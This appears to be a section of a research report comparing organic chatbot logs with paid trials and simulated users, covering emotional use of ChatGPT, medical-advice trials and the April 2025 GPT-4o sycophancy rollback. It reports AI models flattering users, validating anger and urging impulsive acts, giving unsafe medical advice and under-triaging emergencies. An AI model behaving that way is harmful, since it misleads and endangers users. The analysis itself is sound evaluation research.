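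The mix of requests keeps changing within ChatGPT too. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's latest data that practical advice is now the most common category, at 28.1% of requests. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that one message in five seeks information, about as many as ask for writing, and that the share seeking information has grown less than earlier data had suggested. WildChat's collection ended before the fall in writing requests shown in OpenAI's data. Anyone who uses WildChat to predict how a new model will fail has to account for its including requests that have since become less common.

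Companies decide what their figures include. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, leaving out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use as a result. The share for coding in the table above is low partly because programmers do their work in another product.

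Outsiders also can't reread the conversations behind these figures or sort them by subject to match PRISM. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026) comes closer because it sorts conversations by subject. It covers a year of ChatGPT use by an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at 10.2% of conversations, when a model assigned each conversation one main subject. The share was 22% when a classifier flagged any health content, including emotional support.

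Politics, government and law came up in 7.8% of the panel's conversations. More than half of those were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% were about society at large. The kind of political debate PRISM encouraged therefore made up about 3.4% of all the panel's conversations. In PRISM, controversies accounted for 30.4% of conversations, and many of the conversations about values were also political. Researchers using PRISM to estimate how often ChatGPT gives an objectionable answer about politics would have to weight those conversations at roughly a tenth, and would still have almost no examples of people trying to work out whether they qualify for a benefit.

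PRISM required participants to rate every reply. In the Rutgers panel, by contrast, users reacted to ChatGPT's answers in only 19% of political conversations and asked for evidence in 0.22%.

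## Emotional use of ChatGPT in a paid trial and on the platform

PRISM and the public logs came from separate projects, but in 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used both paid and organic conversations to study whether talking to ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being. OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment before, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed real conversations, surveyed users and summarised a four-week trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial in full.

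### Real conversations and a survey

To avoid having anyone read private conversations, Phang and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. They wrote 25 of these classifiers and ran them on more than 3 million English-language conversations.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. They followed "power users," who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Neither group represents the many people who only type.

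A pop-up on ChatGPT's website invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. Because the survey ran on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones, it missed some of the people it was about. Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real.

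### The four-week trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online recruitment platform, and 981 completed the study, for which they received $100. Each participant got a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three ways to communicate with ChatGPT and one of three types of conversation. One group typed, one spoke to a formal, neutral voice, and one spoke to a lively voice designed to be more engaging. Within each group, a third of the participants chose their own topics. Another third received a daily personal prompt, such as to reflect on their most treasured memory, and the rest received a daily non-personal one, such as to learn to budget. The nine combinations had an average of 109 people each.

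Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life). The table gives the main differences at the end of the trial, in points on each scale. All are statistically significant after adjusting for people's earlier scores and, in the first three rows, for daily use.

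| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest difference, 0.11 points of dependence, is about a seventh of a standard deviation. The benefits of voice also shrank with longer use. Among heavier users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

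Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

The finding in the last row of the table drew the most attention, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT for longer. People who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.217). Heavy use may have reduced their contact with other people, or a bad month may have led to both the heavy use and the reduced contact.

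Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it would normally be in a randomised trial. Voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, at 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. If longer use makes people lonelier, controlling for usage time hides part of the harm that voice does. The researchers also had to estimate usage time from the gaps between messages, which probably misses some of the time people spend typing.

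### Why voice looked more emotional on the platform

Before the main analysis, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. These logs alone don't establish that voice makes people more emotional, though OpenAI could easily have concluded that from them.

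The trial did not support that conclusion. Participants who spoke to ChatGPT showed no clear increase in emotional signs, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional exchanges among those who typed. Phang and colleagues inferred that the difference in the logs arose because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial removed that choice by assigning participants to voice or text at random.

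The trial doesn't rule out that voice mode affects people who choose to use it. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and participants couldn't pick the voice they heard. Fang and colleagues also suggest that people may have shared more personal things when typing because others could overhear them speaking. Someone who talks in private to a voice they chose might respond quite differently.

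The rates of emotional signs in the trial and on the platform can't be compared directly because the classifiers were applied differently. In the trial, they flagged a conversation if any message tested positive, so long conversations were more likely to be flagged, as in the BlenderBot logs. On the platform, they judged each conversation as a whole. Comparisons within the trial or within the platform data are more reliable than comparisons of rates between the two.

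### How the daily prompts shaped the conversations

Phang and colleagues warn that the daily prompts strongly influenced what people talked about. Participants with personal prompts mostly talked about emotional support, small talk and advice, while those with non-personal prompts asked for explanations, ideas and advice. The first group also showed more signs of emotional use, as the researchers had expected. We would therefore learn little about ordinary ChatGPT use by averaging all the groups. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages in ordinary use concerned relationships or personal reflection.

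The prompts may also have weakened the attachment the researchers wanted to study. Phang and colleagues thought that assigning topics and voices would reduce emotional use because most of it is voluntary. A prompt can get someone to describe a treasured memory without making them want to return to ChatGPT. This could explain why people given personal prompts ended up less dependent than those who chose their own topics, even though they were slightly lonelier.

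Participants who chose their own topics came closest to organic use and spent the most time with ChatGPT, at 6.02 minutes a day. Within this group, people who heard the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. The researchers assigned the voices at random, so the voice probably changed what people wanted to discuss. A company that changes its chatbot's personality may therefore change the mix of conversations it has to plan for.

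### A small group of heavy users

On the platform, emotional use was concentrated among a few people. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of these users showed them in almost none of their conversations, often less than 1%. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. All 6,000 were exceptionally heavy users of voice, so the top tenth of ordinary users would probably show these signs much less often.

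Over the following weeks, signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most power users but kept increasing for a small number. The decline is hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day when they had used voice unusually heavily. If emotional use also tends to be higher on such days, some decline was likely anyway.

Use was also uneven in the trial, though far less so than on the platform. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, close to the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. The deciles with the highest use showed significant increases in dependence and decreases in socialising. In the top decile, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic.

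Harm to so few people can easily be missed in an average. Suppose ChatGPT made 1% of users one point lonelier and had no effect on anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by 0.01 points, a third of the smallest loneliness difference in the table. In a trial of 981 people, about ten would be harmed, or roughly one in each of its nine groups.

### The people a paid trial misses

The people most attached to ChatGPT had little reason to join the trial. They already had accounts, perhaps with months of saved conversations, whereas the trial gave participants a new account and often told them what to discuss. Fang and colleagues monitored participants for extreme use and found none. The trial could therefore show the effects of a little daily use on fairly typical people, but not the effects of talking to ChatGPT for hours.

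The payment probably also kept some participants in the trial who would otherwise have stopped. They would have given up $100 by quitting, whereas the unpaid players of the fantasy game could stop without losing money. The scores of participants who stayed only for the money can't show how ChatGPT affects people who keep using it because they like it.

Fang and colleagues excluded from the results people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, returned surveys late or barely used the chatbot. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,558 (61%) did not count as completing the study. Many may have lost interest or run into technical problems, but if some left because ChatGPT made them feel worse, the results make it look safer than it was.

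Each of the nine groups still had at least 99 people at the end, so no condition seems to have lost far more people than the others. But different kinds of people could have left each group. If, for example, lonely people quit the neutral voice condition and busy people quit the text condition, the final groups would no longer be comparable.

Organic logs include the heaviest users and the people who quit, but they don't show why someone quit or how they felt afterwards. A woman who stops using ChatGPT may have made new friends, or she may have moved to another chatbot. OpenAI could have asked its users, but people who have left are unlikely to see a pop-up on its website.

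### How common emotional and crisis conversations are

Companies can estimate prevalence from far more conversations than any trial could collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports figures for three kinds of crisis or attachment. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) report figures for much broader categories.

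| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
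| Anthropic, April 2025 | Conversations with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | People asking what they should do in their own lives | About 6% of conversations, one per user |

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so 0.15% of them would be more than 600,000 people. The same share of the paid trial's 981 participants would be one or two people.

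OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably because such rare events are hard to measure. For example, if 0.10% of users really show a certain sign, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 0.15% of users. Nearly half of those flags would be false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, the total would rise to 0.28% even if users behaved the same way. OpenAI's three categories also overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

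OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. On one set about mental health, its automated graders judged only 27% of replies from an earlier version of GPT-5 acceptable. OpenAI had chosen examples that were likely to make the model fail, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model replied acceptably to distressed users in general.

Anthropic's 2.9% includes people who wanted counselling, coaching, companionship, relationship advice, or romantic or sexual roleplay. It leaves out people writing stories and people asking for medical information, even if they were worried. The 6% from 2026 includes questions about careers, money and health, and only 12% of those conversations were about relationships. It also counts one conversation per user, so a daily user has no more weight than an occasional one. The two figures are therefore not evidence that emotional use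 of Claude doubled in a year.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category. This doesn't necessarily contradict the concentration that OpenAI found, because Anthropic sampled conversations at random from a period of less than two weeks. If it sampled one conversation in a hundred, someone who had 50 emotional conversations in that time would most likely not appear in the sample. Anthropic says that there may still be power users, but that they don't drive its results.

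In the 2026 data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of personal guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. If paid participants argue as little as the crowdworker with the invented coworker, a study of their conversations would probably underestimate sycophancy.

### Later trials

Later trials included some of the comparisons that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people, and the word games were more habit-forming.

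Kirk, who led the PRISM study, also led a much larger British trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model tried to build a relationship and assigned people either emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. In the daily group 89% finished, so a month-long study can keep most of its participants.

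Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. This result and the word-game trial make it less likely that ChatGPT caused the slight drop in loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed.

The relationship-seeking models increased attachment. People who used them scored about six points higher out of 100 on sadness at the end of conversations than people who used more distant models. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the study's end date may have contributed. The relationship-seeking models were also 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A one-off study like PRISM couldn't have detected this narrowing.

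In the British trial, emotional topics made people rely on the model more than political ones did, whereas Fang and colleagues found less dependence with personal prompts than with a free choice of topic. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons were different and the British trial's measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice. A person is more likely to get advice they can act on from a conversation about their marriage than from one about government policy.

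Before the British trial began, 33% of its 2,028 participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. The 33% is compatible with Anthropic's 2.9%, because someone who asks for comfort once and for spreadsheet help all year counts fully in the survey but hardly at all in the logs.

All these trials gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the WildChat team) instead paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Software blocked the assistants in their browsers.

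Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This suggests that even practical use can replace contact with other people. The earlier trial could easily have missed this effect because it looked for it in emotional conversations.

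The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent using ChatGPT. This is a reason to doubt that daily use explains the heavier users' loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial, although people in the later study estimated their own minutes.

Payment affected this trial too. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel less lonely without it. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to stop using AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the people most dependent on it.

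## Paid participants acting as patients in a medical advice trial

The OpenAI and MIT trial measured how people felt after using a chatbot. Medical advice is easier to score, because doctors can agree in advance on what a person with certain symptoms should do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong and where to get treatment. Much research on health chatbots involves no members of the public. A review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found 14 studies of chatbots meant to help patients communicate, 11 of which evaluated only what the chatbots wrote.

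In autumn 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and paid them £2.25 each. Participants read a medical scenario and decided what to do as though it were happening to them. In one, "you" are a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details that participants had to filter out. Most participants did two of the ten scenarios.

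The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searched the web before it answered) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from those four doctors' lists.

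Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
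| Right course of action: model given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right course of action: participant's final answer | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in at most about 48% of cases. Everyone received the same fee and acted out the same scenarios, so carelessness among paid participants can't by itself explain why the chatbot groups were worse than the control group at naming conditions.

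The 60-point gap in naming conditions may be partly due to the scoring. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were paid £2.25, and someone who has already decided to go to hospital has little reason to keep listing diseases. The gap in choosing a course of action was much smaller, at about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. Choosing the right course of action probably matters more to patients, since a person with meningitis who goes straight to hospital doesn't need to know what the disease is called.

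### Where information went missing

The models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation with participants than when given the full scenario. Participants then named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in those conversations. Most of the total drop therefore occurred after the models had named a relevant condition.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

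Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of the model's inconsistency, but the replies may have differed because only the first participant said the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, since the other symptoms were alarming enough to call for emergency care.

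Some participants left out information for reasons other than forgetting. One appeared to hold back information to test the model's suggestions. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how much useful advice the model could give.

When the models suggested the right condition, they usually suggested wrong ones too. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. They had only the scenario to check the suggestions against. A person with real stomach pain can press where it hurts, notice that the pain gets worse after meals and ask the chatbot about that.

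### Simulated patients

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the patient instead. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. In each one, GPT-4o read a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers instructed it to write briefly in everyday language and not to invent symptoms.

The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

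Simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients were 10 points more accurate at choosing the course of action in one scenario than in another, people were on average only 2 to 3 points more accurate. The two groups' accuracy at naming conditions showed no relationship, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a weak one. A developer who relied on simulated patients could end up fixing scenarios that people already handled well.

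Later comparisons with real users help explain the higher scores. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 215 of them about health, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT and Gemma models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102, revealed more about their invented lives and praised the chatbot more. A model trained on real users' messages behaved more like them overall, but wrote only 90 words. The extra background that the GPT and Gemma users gave makes the chatbot's task easier than it would be with the public.

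In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the start of 2,000 WildChat conversations and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. The real users had stopped in 1,239 cases (62%), but every model continued at least 87% of the time. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task. Their messages were closer to the real users' than the models' were in grammar, but not in vocabulary, meaning or style. The researchers were only slightly better than chance at predicting which users would stop.

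Some mismatch was inevitable, because two people might reply differently to the same message even if neither were acting. Still, standing in for a stranger was hard, and Bean and colleagues had asked all their participants to do it.

### Whether a real patient would tell a chatbot more

Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk. They acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of being ill. Some later accounts don't mention this limitation. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes the participants as real users who "conveyed their own problem," and a Science News headline, "Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots," similarly mislabels the scenarios as real-world questions. Even Bean and colleagues write at one point that patients misjudged their own symptoms, although the symptoms came from the scenarios.

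A real patient would probably tell the chatbot more, because she knows things that no scenario includes. If the chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to her shoulder, she can answer, while a participant may find nothing about it in the text. She also has a reason to persist when the advice doesn't fit. Similarly, people logging in to their own bank accounts seemed more careful than people playing a role.

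Doctors had already chosen the important symptoms for the scenario and described them in a short text in plain words. A real patient has to notice, without that help, that her tiredness and breathlessness might be connected, and remember when each began. She may also be embarrassed, or hope that it's nothing. The participants also knew from the start that they would have to choose a service and name conditions, which would have reminded them what they needed to find out.

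Doctors normally draw out this information by taking a history, which often brings them close to a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. Bean's participants started with a nearly complete history, and many still left parts of it out. Real patients would have to put the history together themselves, so I would not assume they do better just because they care more.

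People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. In an experiment by Reis and colleagues, 500 people wrote simulated reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms for a supposed chatbot or doctor. The reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the person needed care. The chatbot reports averaged about 228 characters, compared with 255 for the doctor, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The participants were also acting, so the experiment can't show whether patients tell a chatbot more than actors do.

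A patient who says more may also say things that mislead the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on borderline cases. When a case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the advice changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care.

### What people ask about their own health

Public chat logs show how people write when nobody has given them a scenario. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthChat-11K, a dataset of about 11,000 health conversations found in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M using a language model. The dataset's roughly 25,000 user messages averaged 24 tokens, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn.

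This is weaker evidence that real patients say very little than it seems, because many people in these logs were not describing symptoms. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of message, and someone who asks what a vasectomy is has no reason to give their medical history. A fair comparison with Bean's participants would include only people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms.

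Some of the omissions did matter. One person asked how to lower a laboratory result and only later mentioned that a doctor had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples like this but don't estimate how common they are.

The logs also contain leading questions, which Bean's scenarios were unlikely to produce. In about 23% of messages asking about treatment, the user proposed an answer, for example by asking whether a particular drug would work instead of which drug would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 18 of them (24%). One parent wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home, and the model explained how to do it after correctly warning that only a professional should. Real patients may want the chatbot to approve a remedy they already favour, so trials with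 paid participants could underestimate sycophancy in medical advice.

HealthChat-11K includes only English conversations that the original datasets had not labelled toxic, so it may be missing some questions about sexual health. Paruchuri and colleagues suspect that people were more restrained because they knew the logs would become public. Some apparent patients were probably students or researchers, and some people posed as doctors to get around a model's restrictions. Nobody knows what was wrong with the people who were ill, so the logs can't show how often they reached the right conclusion.

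Researchers at Google instead recruited people who already had a health question. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 US adults to discuss their question with two chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes each. One was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other was a version the researchers had trained to ask for missing details, and it showed its questions and answer in separate columns.

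| | Ordinary Gemini | Version that asks for details |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with a specific clarifying question | 8.0% | 87.7% |
| First replies with no question | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Mean turns, questions about the cause of symptoms | 3.29 | 4.96 |
| Mean turns, other health questions | 4.44 | 3.43 |

Participants using the second version answered its questions far more often than they volunteered details to the ordinary one. They found it more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The difference in length for questions unrelated to symptoms could be due to chance.

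Earlier interviews by the same team show that how a chatbot asks questions also affects whether people answer. When it asked short questions before giving advice, all ten participants answered at least one. In the next round, the questions appeared within longer answers, and only one participant in ten replied directly. Another thought the questions were rhetorical, to be considered alone.

How much a patient reveals therefore depends heavily on whether the chatbot asks questions. A real patient can answer almost any question about her symptoms, but the ordinary Gemini rarely asked one in its first reply. An actor and a patient might look much alike with a chatbot that never asks questions, but very different with one that does.

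Sayres and colleagues asked whether people have the same trouble with their own concerns as Bean's participants had with assigned scenarios. Their results suggest that people leave out useful context until someone asks for it. But they didn't give anyone an assigned scenario for comparison, and they measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was correct.

The conversations also differed somewhat from organic use. Participants had to spend three minutes with each chatbot and had agreed not to treat its answers as advice. They averaged 3.69 turns with the ordinary version, while HealthChat-11K has about 2.3 user messages per conversation. The models and questions differ, but the three-minute minimum probably kept some people talking longer than they would have at home.

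### Newer models and patients who are ill

All three models in Bean's trial are now old, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance because newer models are likely to do better on medical tests. They add that it's unclear whether such gains would help real users. Their data give reason for doubt, since the models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions for which fewer than 20% of participants gave a correct answer. A better model could also ask better questions, which exam scores wouldn't measure. Real patients might do worse than participants who read a clear summary of their symptoms, so the results aren't a lower bound for patients.

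A much larger trial in China compared DeepSeek with a search engine. The registry record in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results appear to be public yet. According to Syfrah, participants guessed first, used their assigned tool and then revised their answers. This design would show how much each tool changed a person's mind, which Bean's trial couldn't, but the trial still relied on written scenarios.

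Researchers have tested newer products without any participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the service after its launch in January 2026. The service underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. The test can expose a dangerous fault in the model, but it can't show whether a frightened person would have followed the advice.

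Bean's comparison with the control group is also less secure than public statements about it suggest. On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. In the trial, the control group was better at naming conditions, but the groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The scenarios may also have favoured searching. The researchers drafted them from UK clinical guidance, and many people in the control group used the NHS website. If the scenarios used words similar to those on health websites, participants could have found a matching page more easily than patients who have to choose their own words. Nobody has tested this, but acting as patients could therefore have affected the two groups differently.

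Sumant Ranji, a doctor who discussed the trial in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argued that the decisive test would use real cases. Such a test could recruit people who have booked a doctor's appointment, randomly assign them a chatbot or a search engine, and compare their conclusions with the doctor's diagnosis. Trials with patients are possible. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients who used a chatbot before seeing a specialist rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who didn't. But that trial asked patients about their experience of the consultation, not whether they could identify their own condition.

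Organic use could supply far more cases. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions from 2025 that people started for themselves on Symptomate, a free symptom checker. The logs record the advice and what some users said they would do next. To learn whether the advice was right, researchers would also need to know what a doctor later found.

Neither approach would work well for the most serious conditions. People with a suspected brain haemorrhage don't book appointments in advance, and researchers couldn't ask them to chat with a model before getting care. Researchers will probably still need actors for such cases, but they can base the scenarios on real patients. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases reported to the authorities because the patient had received the wrong triage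 advice. The symptom checker assessed 91% of them correctly, but it received the facts from a written case, so the test didn't measure whether patients would have supplied those facts themselves.

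## The GPT-4o update that testers doubted and users liked

In April 2025, some OpenAI testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but the ordinary users who tried it liked it. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the update, then had to withdraw it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Unlike the patients in the medical trial, who were pretending, the users whose approval misled OpenAI were using ChatGPT for their own purposes.

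OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, according to The New York Times. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

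### The evidence before release

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update. The last was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

| Evidence | Who took part | What they were asked to do | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody; the model answered prepared prompts | Nothing | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
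| Expert testing | Experienced model designers at OpenAI | Spend time with the model and judge how it behaves | Their impressions | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | For riskier launches, expert testers inside and outside OpenAI | Look for known and new harms | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| A/B test | A small number of ChatGPT users | Nothing beyond their normal use | Thumbs up and down, choices between two replies, usage | Users liked it |

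No test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The New York Times pointed out that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

According to the newspaper, engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

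The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the testers did identify sycophancy, OpenAI knew about the problem and decided that users' approval mattered more.

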